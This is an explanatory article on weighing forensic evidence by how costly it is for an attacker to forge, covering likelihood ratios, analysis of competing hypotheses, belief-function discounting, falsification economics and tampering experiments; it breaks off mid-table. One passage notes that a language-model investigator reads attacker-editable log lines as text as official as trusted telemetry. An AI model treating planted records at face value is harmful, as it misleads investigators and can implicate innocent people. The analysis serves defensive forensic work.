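# Weighting security evidence by how costly it is for an attacker to forge

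## What does it mean to weigh evidence by what it would cost to forge?

Investigators of a computer break-in rely almost entirely on computer records, such as logs, timestamps and copies of network traffic. An intruder who took over a machine could have written or changed many of the records kept on it, but usually had much less power over records kept elsewhere. Weighing evidence by forging cost means giving a record more influence on the conclusion the harder it would have been for the intruder to forge. Intelligence analysts and scholars of diplomacy worked on versions of this problem before forensic examiners did. It now also applies to language models, which some security teams use to read these records and propose what happened.

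Suppose someone copied customer files from a company's server one night through an employee's account. Hypothesis I (for insider) is that the employee did it. Hypothesis O is that an outside intruder had gained access to the account. Three records point to the employee. The command history in the account's home directory lists the copying commands among the employee's ordinary work. The copying script's timestamps are from the previous afternoon, when the employee was at a desk in the office. A comment in the script contains the employee's initials.

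Three other records suggest an outsider. A sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded that the script was started by a remote-access program the company doesn't use, and sent that record to another server within seconds. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, recorded the files being sent to an unfamiliar address. The identity provider, the separate service that checks employees' passwords, logged a sign-in to the account that night from a device it had no record of.

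Counting gives three against three. The picture changes once the investigator asks who could have produced each record falsely.

| Record | Points to | Who could have written it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Command history | Employee | Anyone holding the account |
| File timestamps | Employee | Anyone holding the account |
| Initials in the script | Employee | Whoever wrote the script |
| Kernel-level process event | Outsider | Someone who controlled the kernel before the event left, or the server that received it |
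| Network-tap record | Outsider | Someone who controlled the tap or its storage |
| Sign-in log | Outsider | Someone with control over the identity provider's records |

If O is true, the intruder already had the means and a reason to produce the first three records. Falsifying any of the other three would have required control of something the account does not give access to. The employee could also have written the first three, but had no evident reason to plant evidence against themselves.

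### The terms, and two ways of comparing hypotheses

All six records are artifacts, digital traces that an investigator reads as evidence. The kernel event, the tap record and the sign-in log are also telemetry, the records that sensors produce continuously about processes, files, network traffic and sign-ins. The forging cost of an artifact is what an attacker must spend, control or risk to make a false one appear and pass as genuine. It depends on who is forging. Someone already inside the account can type a false line into the command history in a moment, but someone with no access to the server would have to break in first.

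Forging cost differs from forging probability, *f*, which is the chance under a given hypothesis that the attacker forged the artifact. Even when forging cost is low, *f* may also be low if nobody had a motive to forge the artifact or the attacker never thought of it.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an artifact favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the artifact if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true:

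LR = P(artifact | I) / P(artifact | O)

Suppose the employee's initials would turn up in 20 of every 100 such thefts by an employee, but in only 1 of every 100 by an intruder. The ratio is then 20, which favours I quite strongly, whereas a ratio of 1 would favour neither. An intruder might type those initials on purpose, so the possibility of forgery mostly raises the probability of seeing them under O, which moves the ratio towards 1.

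Analysts who prefer not to put numbers on these judgments often use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure developed by Richards Heuer. He spent 24 years as a CIA operations officer and, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, researched and taught the deception practices of opposing services in one of his last postings in the United States. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), the analyst lists the plausible hypotheses and the relevant evidence and arguments, then sets them out in a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst first works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and drops items that fit all of them equally well. Heuer compares such items to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Then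 the analyst works down the columns. The hypothesis with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely. Marks in its favour count for much less, because a long list of evidence can be consistent with almost anything. Finally, the analyst tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items, reports the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future observations that would change the judgment.

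If we take each item at face value, the matrix for the company's case has three minuses under each hypothesis, the same tie as before. Heuer treats the count of minuses as only a rough first ranking and suggests two refinements to the cells. The first is a numerical probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, which is what we need to compute a likelihood ratio. The second is a scale for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake the item, or how much incentive they would have to do so. This scale is essentially a measure of forging cost, but it is optional, and Heuer gives no rule for how a high score should change the marks.

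That omission matters because ACH gives the most weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. One contradictory item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, so an attacker could get the true one rejected by planting a single item. *Analysis of Competing Hypothesis* (Fleisher and Bensoussan, 2007), a set of teaching slides for a business-analysis textbook, lists among the method's weaknesses that it can make analysts easier to deceive and that people reason poorly about false or missing evidence.

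A language-model investigator does much the same job in software. A language model receives an alert, queries stores of security records, reads the results, and proposes or ranks explanations of the incident. All six artifacts in the example would reach the model as text, and a line from a file the intruder could edit would look as official as a line from the network tap. Unless the system labels each line with its source and who could write to that source, the model has to infer this from the wording or work without that information.

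### Four things an attacker can do to the evidence

An attacker can fabricate, alter, or erase a record, or stage a real action. These differ in cost, and a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about another, though people tend to call them all tampering.

To fabricate is to create a record of something that never happened. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey (2002) described Unix systems on which any ordinary user could add a fabricated entry to the main system log and choose everything in it, including the time, except the machine's name. He also discussed a web server log that recorded an intrusion. Casey observed that the intruder could run commands on the server and so could have fabricated the entry that recorded the attack, or deleted others.

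Altering means changing a record of something that did happen, such as moving a file's timestamp from early morning to the previous afternoon. This can make the record harder to doubt, since other evidence will confirm the part that is true.

Attackers can erase records to mislead investigators who draw conclusions from missing evidence. Casey noted that intruders with administrator rights commonly removed their own sessions from a system's login history, so a history that shows no intruder is weak evidence that there was none. Heuer has analysts ask what they should expect to see if each hypothesis were true. When that evidence is missing, he has them ask whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or someone is concealing it.

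A staged action is a real action performed in order to mislead, and uncompromised sensors record it accurately. Suppose the employee did steal the files and wanted the theft to look like an outsider's work. They could have installed the strange remote-access program and signed in at night from a borrowed laptop, through a relay in another country. The kernel event, the tap record and the sign-in log would all be accurate, yet all three would wrongly suggest an outsider. The high cost of forging these records doesn't help here, because nobody forged them. The relevant cost is that of carrying out the act, which in this case is fairly low.

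Casey similarly notes that an internet address may not be the true origin of an event, even when several independent sources agree that it was involved, because people can connect through intermediary machines. In one investigation that overlooked this, officers took a warrant to a suspected hacker's home in California and found a frightened, innocent person whose computer had been compromised.

So the table greatly weakens the three artifacts that point to the employee, but it does not settle the company's case in favour of O. For the other three, the remaining question is whether the employee could have staged what the records show, rather than whether the records are false. An investigator can check that, for example by finding out where the new device came from.

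### What earlier rankings put in order

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states judge one another's intentions. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises it as a distinction between signals, which an actor can easily send whatever it intends, and indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. Jervis wanted to use governments' words and behaviour to predict what they would do next, but his two reasons for trusting an index also apply to computers. Falsifying the tap record is costly, and a remote thief has to move the files across some network, so traffic is integral to the theft even if the address at the far end is easy to change. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices, so he did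 not think they were immune to deception.

Casey's scale ranks digital data by how certain an examiner can be of them. He would have preferred a calculation, but found that for a typical log entry the uncertainties about time, origin and tampering were too many, and their interaction too unclear, for one to be possible. He proposed seven levels instead:

| Level | What the evidence is like |
|---|---|
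| C0 | It contradicts known facts |
| C1 | It is highly questionable, for example because entries are missing or there are signs of tampering |
| C2 | It comes from one source with no protection against tampering |
| C3 | Its source is harder to tamper with, but there is too little of it for a firm conclusion, or it has unexplained inconsistencies |
| C4 | It has protection against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree |
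| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties left |
| C6 | It is tamper-proof and beyond question (Casey knew of no such source) |

The scale rates evidence largely by how hard it is to forge. An ordinary system-log entry gets C2, a login history that only an administrator can change gets C3, and a cryptographically signed entry gets C4. Agreement between independent sources also gets C4, but sources count as independent here only if forging each one would take separate effort. One intruder in one account could have produced the command history, the timestamps and the initials, so their agreement adds little.

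Casey specified that the levels apply to data and not to conclusions drawn from them, since people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data, as happened with the house in California. His later teaching slides, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), remind students that they observe only the results of an event. The slides describe the examiner's task as showing how well the evidence fits different possible causes, which is closer to a likelihood ratio than to a single grade per record.

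Security teams are more likely to know the Pyramid of Pain, from a blog post of the same name (Bianco, 2013). It ranks indicators, the traces defenders use to recognise an attacker, by how much trouble the attacker has when defenders learn to detect and block them. File hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) are at the bottom, because changing one bit of the file gives a new hash. The next levels up are internet addresses, domain names, traces that tools leave on networks and machines, and the tools themselves. The attacker's habits of working are at the top, because new habits take the longest to learn.

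Bianco's pyramid measures the cost of losing an indicator, which can differ a good deal from the cost of forging one. A hash is trivial for an attacker to abandon, yet Bianco calls it the most accurate indicator, since two different files almost never share one. Names are harder to abandon but easier to forge. Bianco's example of a trace in the middle of the pyramid is a scanning tool that sends web servers a distinctive string, sometimes the attacker's own name. Blocking that string forces the attacker to work out what gave the tool away, but typing somebody else's name there takes no effort. The initials in the company's script are the same sort of artifact. An extension of the Pyramid by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, adds a second dimension for how hard each data source is to manipulate, which is closer to the cost of forging.

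### Easy to forge and still true

An artifact that anyone could have forged may still be genuine. Most command histories are accurate, and the one on the company's server may be accurate even if O is true, because an intruder using the account could have typed the copying commands and the system could have recorded them correctly. The history would look much the same under either hypothesis, so the investigator gives it less weight by moving its likelihood ratio towards 1. This does not mean that someone tampered with the file, and it does not by itself make the history evidence for an intruder.

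Casey distinguished between evidence that is easy to forge and evidence that shows signs of forgery when he graded a timestamp from a 1995 homicide. The suspect said he was at work during the murder, and his alibi rested largely on when someone had last configured a network device. The device took its time from a management console that the suspect fully controlled. Investigators believed he had fabricated the record days after the crime, but they had not seized the console in their first search, and nobody could establish afterwards whether he had. Because the timestamp was easy to falsify but there was no evidence that anyone had falsified it, Casey graded it C2 rather than C1. The alibi remained unconfirmed, and the court convicted the man.

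The opposite mistake is to dismiss any evidence simply because it could have been forged. Hosch (2018), in *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, a conference talk on experiments in evidence tampering, describes what lawyers call the Trojan horse defence, in which a defendant accepts that the incriminating files were on the device but says that somebody else put them there. A defendant can say this about nearly any file. A lack of visible tampering doesn't refute the claim, since Heuer warns that a well-planned deception should leave little evidence and that an analyst should not reject the possibility before searching systematically. He recommends taking the deceiver's place and working through motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. A claim of forgery that requires a stolen password and a minute's work should then be taken more seriously than one that requires simultaneous control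 of the server, the tap and the identity provider.

Records can also be wrong when nobody has forged them. Casey reported the clock errors of 355 computers on a university network, and four of the clocks were more than six years slow. In a harassment case he describes, a login history showed the main suspect connected for over five days, including the time of one of the acts. The system had failed to record the suspect's logout, and a second log, of the programs each user had run, implicated someone else. A high forging cost protects a record against deliberate falsification, but not against a wrong clock or a broken sensor, which need a separate check.

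## How does the possibility of forgery change what a record proves?

If investigators can put a number on the chance that an easily forged record was forged, they can use probability theory to work out how much less to trust it. They do this by correcting the likelihood ratio. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, call this ratio a valid measure of what evidence is worth because, by Bayes' theorem, a higher ratio means a larger rise in the probability of the hypothesis. The investigator multiplies the odds on the hypothesis before seeing the record by the ratio to get the odds afterwards.

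### One artifact that an intruder could have forged

Take the timestamps that place the copying script in the afternoon, when the employee was at a desk, and call them *e*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that such timestamps would turn up in 60 of every 100 thefts by an employee, so that P(e | I) = 0.6. If an outsider did it, *e* could have come about in two ways. With probability *f* the intruder forged it, and we assume for now that forging always succeeds. With probability 1 − *f* the intruder forged nothing, and *e* would then appear by accident with some small probability *g*, perhaps because the intruder reused an old script. The two ways exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

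P(e | O) = (1 − f) g + f

LR = P(e | I) / ((1 − f) g + f)

Let *g* be 0.02. If forgery were impossible, the ratio would be 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, and an investigator who started at even odds would end up about 97 percent sure that the employee did it. At *f* = 0.3, P(e | O) rises to 0.314 and the ratio falls to about 1.9, so the same investigator would be only 66 percent sure. At *f* = 0.001, the ratio is still about 28.6. A remote possibility of forgery therefore barely weakens a single artifact as evidence, and the argument that any record could in theory be false is a weak objection to this one.

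The formula also limits the ratio to at most P(e | I) / *f*, because the accident term (1 − *f*) *g* cannot be negative. At *f* = 0.3 the limit is 2, even if the artifact would arise by accident only once in a billion cases. Peculiar details, such as a private nickname in a comment, make *g* smaller but do not reduce *f*. They may even raise *f*, since people tend to find such details persuasive and a forger would choose them for that reason. To raise the limit, the investigator needs evidence about *f* itself, such as a copy of the timestamps in a backup that the intruder could not reach.

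Forensic statisticians use the same formula to account for laboratory error in DNA matching, where *g* is the chance that an unrelated person shares the profile and *f* is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between samples that differ. If one person in a billion shares the profile but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons of differing samples, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, not a billion.

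### Three artifacts behind one password

The initials and the command history support the same conclusion as the timestamps, but the three are not independent evidence. An intruder who took over the account could write all three in one sitting, and someone who took the trouble to forge the timestamps would want the rest to agree with them. It is therefore wrong to multiply their ratios as if they were independent. If each has the figures just used, the product is 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000, which looks like near certainty. Correcting each ratio for *f* = 0.3 before multiplying reduces the product to about 7, but that calculation still assumes independence.

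The alternative is to treat the three as a set with a single forging probability. With probability *f* the intruder forged the whole set, and otherwise all three would have to arise by accident:

P(all three | O) = (1 − f) g³ + f = 0.7 × 0.000008 + 0.3 ≈ 0.3

P(all three | I) = 0.6³ = 0.216

LR = 0.216 / 0.3 = 0.72

The three traces looked like overwhelming evidence against the employee, but they are now slight evidence for an intruder. The ratio falls below 1 on the assumption that the traces are independent, so that a guilty employee who leaves one is no more likely to leave the others. All three would then appear in only about one employee theft in five, whereas a forger leaves all three every time. But an employee who is careless about one trace may well be careless about all of them. At the extreme, where a guilty employee leaves either all three traces or none, P(all three | I) is 0.6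 and the ratio is 2.

The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent when O is true, which hardly matters here because the accident term is so small. It assumes that the forger always completes the set, though a forger who sometimes stopped after one or two artifacts would make complete sets rarer under O. It also assumes that the guilty employee never plants anything. But if 0.3 is the chance that an intruder forged the complete set, the ratio can't exceed 2 whatever we assume about independence, because the ceiling applies to the set just as it does to one artifact.

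The investigator should group artifacts by the access someone would need to forge them, and give each group one *f*. They can still multiply ratios from different groups if no single capability would let someone forge artifacts in both and the groups are not dependent in some other way. The timestamps and the network-tap record belong to different groups if the intruder holds only the employee's account, but to the same group if the intruder also controls the tap's storage.

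### Trust weights and Shafer's discounting

A simpler correction is to shrink each ratio according to how far the investigator trusts the artifact. Poh, Suki and colleagues, in *Anti-Forensic Resistant Likelihood Ratio Computation*, proposed this in 2014 for fingerprints that a criminal might have planted to incriminate somebody else. They multiply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

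log LR (adjusted) = w × log LR

This is the same as raising the ratio to the power *w*. At *w* = 1 the evidence keeps its full strength, and at *w* = 0 it has none. To derive the rule, they raise the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to the power *w* and rescale so the probabilities still add up to one. The rescaling leaves a second term that does not depend on the evidence, which they drop because they expect it to be close to zero. The weight is the probability that the print is genuine. They calculate it with Bayes' theorem from a prior, which the investigator sets for each case, and a measurement of how much the image looks like a live finger.

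Poh and colleagues tested the rule on 8,000 images of live fingerprints and fakes made in five materials, including gelatine and wood glue. Under the ordinary calculation, the fakes scored about as high as genuine matches. The weighted calculation lowered their scores, though they still overlapped with the genuine ones. It discounted the fakes more effectively when the team added an investigator's opinion, setting the prior probability that a print was genuine at 0.8 for live prints and 0.2 for fakes. The team knew which prints were fake when it set those priors, so this experiment measures how much a correct suspicion helps. An investigator who distrusts a genuine print weakens good evidence, so Poh and colleagues' claim that a wrong opinion does no worse than the ordinary calculation holds only when the investigator mistakenly trusts a fake.

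For one artifact, the rule can come close to the mixture formula. With *w* = 0.2, a ratio of 30 becomes about 2.0, against 1.9 from the formula at *f* = 0.3. For the three artifacts together, the rule gives about 7.7, while the joint calculation gives 0.72. The rule shrinks each artifact's ratio separately and then multiplies the results, so it doesn't account for the intruder's ability to forge all three at once. No weight can fully correct this, because a weight between 0 and 1 cannot reduce the combined ratio of 27,000 to below 1.

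The rule also sets no upper limit on the weighted ratio. If a single artifact had a ratio of a million, a weight of 0.2 would reduce it to about 16, while the mixture formula with *f* = 0.3 would still give 2. An investigator with a dozen log lines from one machine also has to solve the problem of shared access, which Poh and colleagues did not set out to solve because they dealt with one print at a time.

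The statistician Glenn Shafer developed an earlier way to discount an unreliable source. In his theory of belief functions, a person can assign belief to a single hypothesis or to a set of them, and belief in the set of all hypotheses means "I don't know". *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) gives his rule. If α is the degree of doubt about the source, we multiply every belief the source supports by 1 − α and move the remainder to "I don't know". Suppose a record taken at face value would prove that the employee did it, and α is 0.3. The employee hypothesis then gets 0.7 and "I don't know" gets 0.3. The intruder hypothesis gets nothing, which is right for a record that someone could have forged but that shows no sign of forgery. This method also has a ceiling, since one discounted source can never give a hypothesis more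 than 1 − α.

Shafer's α is a single number for the source, whereas *f* applies only if O is true. A later version, contextual discounting, comes closer to *f* because it gives the source a separate reliability for each hypothesis. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), which applies the method to medical images, defines this reliability as the degree of belief that the source is reliable if that hypothesis is true. The timestamps could then be fully reliable if the employee did it and much less reliable if an intruder did.

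Combining sources raises the earlier difficulty again, because Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way to pool evidence, assumes that the sources are independent. Under this rule, three records with α = 0.3 that all point to the employee give that hypothesis a belief of 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If one intruder could have forged all three, the belief should have stayed at 0.7. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* observes that independence is especially hard to define in Shafer's version of the theory, which does not use an underlying probability space. With either method, the investigator still has to ask which artifacts one person could have forged together.

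### Why cost is not yet a probability

Forging cost enters these calculations only through *f*, and to get from one to the other we need to know what the attacker wants. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will forge an artifact when

value of misleading the investigator × rise in the chance of doing so > cost of the work + chance of detection × loss if detected

Suppose an intruder values having the employee blamed at 100 units and believes that false timestamps would raise the chance of this by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is 20 units. If forging the timestamps costs 1 unit and carries a 5 percent chance of a discovery that would cost the intruder 100, the expected cost is 6 units and the forgery is worthwhile. Falsifying the tap record might be just as persuasive, but it isn't worthwhile if it requires a second break-in that costs 50.

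The inequality gives a yes or no for one attacker. The investigator doesn't know who the attacker was, so *f* is roughly the share of plausible attackers for whom the answer is yes, excluding those who never thought of forging the record. That share depends on the attackers' skill. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), an economic analysis of decisions based on scores that people can falsify, lets the cost of falsifying depend on both a person's gaming ability and their true score.

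The left side of the inequality, the gain from forging, also depends on how much weight the investigator gives the record. If the timestamps raised the chance of blame by only 4 points, the gain would be 4 and forging them would no longer be worthwhile. But timestamps that nobody has reason to forge deserve more trust, and if the investigator trusts them more, forging them becomes worthwhile again. The tap record doesn't have this problem, because it wouldn't be worth forging even if the investigator gave it full weight.

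### When the forger anticipates the investigator

Economists have studied this circle for decades, mostly in settings such as credit scores, emissions tests and insurance. Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021), in *Test Design under Falsification*, present its simplest form. An agent of good or bad type takes a test, and a receiver then approves or rejects the agent. The agent always wants approval. The receiver wants to approve only good agents and, without a test, would reject everyone. A bad agent can secretly pass itself off as good at a cost *c*. This cost can include expected fines, and we measure it as a fraction of what approval is worth.

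Suppose the test would be perfectly accurate without falsification. If the receiver approves everyone who passes, and *c* is less than 1, every bad agent will falsify. A pass then carries no information, so the receiver should reject everyone. But if the receiver rejects everyone, nobody has a reason to falsify, and a pass becomes reliable again. When *c* is strictly between 0 and 1, this cycle has no stable outcome, so the receiver cannot keep fully trusting a signal that people can profitably forge.

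Skreta and Perez-Richet then find the best test the receiver can commit to in advance. With two types of agent and secret falsification, the probability of approving a good agent can exceed that of approving a bad one by at most *c*. The best test never approves a bad agent and approves a good one with probability *c*. If forging costs 30 percent of what approval is worth, the receiver acts on a good sign only three times in ten, which is just low enough to make forging it unprofitable. The test is useless at *c* = 0 and can be perfectly accurate once *c* reaches 1.

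In the company's case, "approval" means accepting that the employee did it, and only the intruder wants that. The limit still applies, because it comes from the bad agent's incentive to imitate the good one. An employee who could easily stage an outsider's attack would tighten the limit further. The commitment carries over less well, because an investigator can hardly announce that she will ignore seven out of ten good timestamps, chosen at random, and then do so in front of a court.

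Two other results depend on the assumptions. If the receiver can see how much falsification occurred, a forger devalues good results by producing more of them. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that, with two types of agent, a test with many approving grades can then secure the receiver at least half the benefit of full information, even if falsifying is free. A test with only one approving grade secures none of that benefit. If types instead vary continuously and falsification is secret, the best test sets the passing standard above the real threshold, so some qualified agents have to falsify to pass. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes this as productive falsification. It has no obvious use in an investigation, where investigators should be able to accept genuine log entries without embellishment.

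Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight to give data when people manipulate it more as its weight increases. Each person has a natural figure, which the decision-maker wants to estimate, and a gaming ability, which the decision-maker can't observe. The figure a person shows is the natural one plus an exaggeration proportional to gaming ability multiplied by the weight. The weights below are from an example in which natural figures and gaming ability are equally spread out and uncorrelated. The errors follow from the paper's formula if natural figures and gaming ability both average zero.

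| Weight on the data | How the decision-maker arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1.00 |
| 1 | Trusts the data as if nobody manipulated it | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting until the weight suits the manipulation it causes | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |

Fully trusting the data does as badly here as ignoring them. Most of the improvement comes from simply expecting manipulation. Commitment adds a little, although Frankel and Kartik show that it can add a lot in other cases, such as when the people best at gaming have the lowest natural figures. The commitment is hard to keep because people manipulate less at a weight of 0.59, so the data they produce justify a weight of 0.74. If the decision-maker then raises the weight, the manipulation returns.

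The result requires people to differ in gaming ability. If everyone exaggerated equally, the decision-maker could subtract the exaggeration and lose nothing. The result also assumes a weight that is constant across the whole range, a penalty that grows with the square of the error, and a decision-maker who cares only about the natural figure. A forged timestamp is either there or not, so the numbers don't transfer to a break-in, but the reason for giving manipulable evidence less weight than it seems to deserve still applies, provided attackers know how investigators weigh it.

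One of the early models supports similar advice. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied two people who share a risk, one of whom can pay to falsify the outcome that both of them see. Among contracts that leave no reason to falsify, the best one ignores differences between low outcomes, and above that range the payment changes by less than the outcome does. They also found that the best contract overall may tolerate some falsification. The analysis depends on one party being averse to risk and the other indifferent to it, which has no counterpart in an investigation, but the first contract still prevents forgery by paying less for what someone could have faked.

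Evidence can still be useful when lying is widespread. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), a sender wants a receiver to think it is of a higher type than it is, and bigger lies are disproportionately costly. Almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so she is not systematically fooled and can often still tell exactly what type a low sender is. The highest types all make the same top claim because there is nothing higher to claim. The more costly lying is, the closer messages come to the truth. This assumes that the receiver knows the sender's motives and the cost of lying. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) also consider receivers who take messages at face value. A forger who expects to meet such a receiver has a reason to forge, however careful other readers are.

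The ability to commit also matters in the newest work. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who repeatedly tests a worker on probation and can't bind herself to future decisions. An unsuitable worker sees each test before deciding whether to manipulate it, and the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. Investigators are often in the same position, because they weigh evidence case by case and can't promise to keep ignoring records that have become reliable.

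All of these models assume a forger who knows the rule and calculates correctly. Real intruders may be careless, hurried or mistaken about how investigators think. The models are therefore more useful for predicting whether *f* rises or falls when costs or weights change than for estimating its value.

### If nobody can estimate f

This leaves an obvious objection to the mixture formula. Few investigators could say whether *f* is 0.1 or 0.3, and Casey gave up on calculating the certainty of a log entry for much the same reason. How much it matters depends on the case, as the earlier figures show when *f* varies:

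| f | Ratio for one artifact | Ratio for three that one intruder could forge together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27,000 |
| 0.001 | 28.6 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.43 |

If colleagues agree only that *f* for the timestamps is between 0.1 and 0.5, the ratio is between 5.1 and 1.2, and someone who began at even odds would end up between 84 and 54 percent sure. That range is wide, but the timestamps don't come close to settling the case anywhere in it. The investigator can also work backwards from the decision. If she would act only on a ratio of at least 10, a single artifact would need an *f* below about 4 percent. Judging whether someone with the stolen password would forge timestamps less than one time in 25 is much easier than naming an exact probability.

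When opinions about *f* differ, the ratio should be computed from the average *f*. If 0.001 and 0.3 seem equally likely, the average is about 0.15 and the ratio is 3.6. Averaging the two ratios instead would give about 15, which is far too high because the optimistic guess of 0.001 dominates that average.

The objection has more force for sets of artifacts. An *f* of 0.001 barely affects one artifact, but it reduces the figure for three from 27,000 to 214, and at 0.01 three are hardly stronger evidence than one. Investigators will rarely have case data good enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100. The result for a large set of mutually supporting records that share a weakness should therefore be a range, which may span a factor of ten. That range is still more useful than the figure of 27,000, which comes from leaving *f* out and so treating it as zero.

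### Evidence that looks planted

Suppose the comment in the copying script contained the employee's full name and staff number as well as the initials. An investigator might conclude that an intruder planted it, because no thief would identify themselves so plainly, and count it as evidence for O.

Sometimes that is correct. Suppose 6 in 100 outside intrusions leave a comment this crude, and 1 in 100 thefts by employees do so by accident. The comment then favours an intruder by 6 to 1. But a guilty employee could also write it as a double bluff, in order to look framed. If 5 in 100 guilty employees would do this, the chance of seeing the comment when an employee is guilty rises from 1 in 100 to about 6 in 100, and the comment favours neither hypothesis. The ceiling applies in this direction too. With a 5 in 100 chance of a double bluff, the comment can never favour an intruder by more than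 6/5, or 1.2 to 1.

A double bluff is risky, because investigators may take the comment at face value and blame the employee. But if investigators routinely clear people when the evidence against them looks planted, the bluff becomes attractive and the inference loses its value. Senders in Kartik's model also choose what to say with the reader's adjustment in mind, because the receiver expects exaggeration and would mark down a sender who told the plain truth.

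Signs of planting count for more when one side could have produced them much more easily than the other. Frankel and Kartik mention the standard version of this condition from signalling theory, in which people reveal their types completely if the types with more to show also find it easier to show it. A guilty employee and an intruder could type a staff number about equally easily, although the intruder would first have to find it out. But if a record outside the intruder's reach shows that a remote session wrote the comment while the employee was on a flight with no connection, the investigator has good reason to think that somebody else planted it. The strength of that conclusion depends on how hard it would be to forge the outside record or arrange for an accomplice, and the crude look of the comment adds little.

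An attacker could also use the inference to discredit true records. Suppose the employee is guilty and the command history correctly shows the theft. The employee, like anyone else with access to the account, can alter a few entries so that the file looks doctored. An investigator who treats apparent tampering as a sign of a frame-up would then read a true record as evidence of innocence. This helps the employee more than erasing the history, which would only remove evidence against them. An outside intruder could similarly leave an obvious fake beside a genuine trace of their own, hoping the investigator throws out both.

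An investigator can resist this by asking who could have made the signs of tampering. If both the employee and an intruder could easily have altered the history, the alteration has a likelihood ratio near 1. It can leave the history with almost no weight, but it should not turn the history into evidence for the other side. The doubt should also extend only to records that the same access could reach, because a doctored file in the account's home directory is no reason to distrust the network tap. The drawback of this caution is that an employee framed by a clumsy intruder gets little help from the clumsiness and has to rely on records that the intruder could not alter.

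## How hard is it to forge files, timestamps and local logs without being noticed?

The calculations so far assumed that an intruder who tries to forge an artifact always succeeds. A real forger has to change the record and keep an examiner from noticing. Since 2016, researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and their collaborators have run experiments on how hard this is. In most of the experiments, students with some forensic training forged evidence on copies of a computer's disk or memory, and other people tried to tell the forgeries from genuine copies.

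### Planting a website visit

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) began with 14 graduate students, 13 of whom forged evidence. Each received a disk image, a complete copy of a disk, from a Linux machine whose browser had never visited a particular website. They had to make an examiner conclude that someone had visited the site and downloaded pictures during a set period, and could use any tool and change any part of the image. Each student who continued then examined one image, knowing it had a 50% chance of being a forgery.

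The examiners caught all six forgeries they received and cleared four of the five originals. In a second round, the forgers had less control because they had to submit a program to make the changes. This time the examiners made no mistakes, but only two of their six images were forgeries.

Freiling and Hösch found that detecting a forgery consistently took less time than creating it. In the first round, forging took 532 minutes on average, or nearly nine hours, and individual efforts ranged from two hours to 21. In his talk on the experiment, Hösch said that examiners spent about 680 minutes on average identifying a forgery and 386 minutes clearing an original. These averages seem to suggest that forging was quicker than detection, but the 532 minutes include forgeries that nobody went on to examine.

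The one mistaken verdict came from a student who spent longer on the image than almost anyone else. This student found log entries showing that the machine's clock synchronisation was off and took them as proof of forgery. Hösch never learned why the entries were there, but they had nothing to do with tampering. Another student had the hardest time of all with a forgery whose maker had deleted the log files. The tampering was fairly obvious, but the missing logs made it hard to prove.

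### Planting a connection in memory

A memory image is a copy of what a running computer holds in its working memory. In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), 23 students tried to forge one, playing a corrupt investigator who wants a suspect's laptop to show a connection to an illegal server. They took 927 minutes on average, nearly twice as long as the disk forgers. None of the 23 had worked with memory images before.

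Student examiners cleared all 12 originals they received and caught eight of the ten forgeries. The two forgeries they missed had taken longer to make than the others. One of the two examiners who missed them had looked at the image for only an hour and had not taken part in the forging task. Examiners who caught a forgery needed 375 minutes on average.

The researchers then used the same kind of images in a contest at a forensics conference in 2019, where 15 teams had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 images each. They analysed the results of only five teams, leaving out those that arrived late, stopped early, judged too few images or clearly guessed most of their answers. The five teams correctly identified 75 of 91 forgeries and 84 of 92 originals. These teams also guessed at times. Their median recorded time on a missed forgery was eight seconds, though the software recorded only the time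 since a team had last opened an image.

### Removing a visit, and what the later experiments taught

Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, reviewed these results and added three experiments in which the forger had to remove traces of a real website visit.

| Forger's task | Examiners | Forgeries caught | Originals cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
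| Add a website visit, with full control | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a website visit, through a program | Students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
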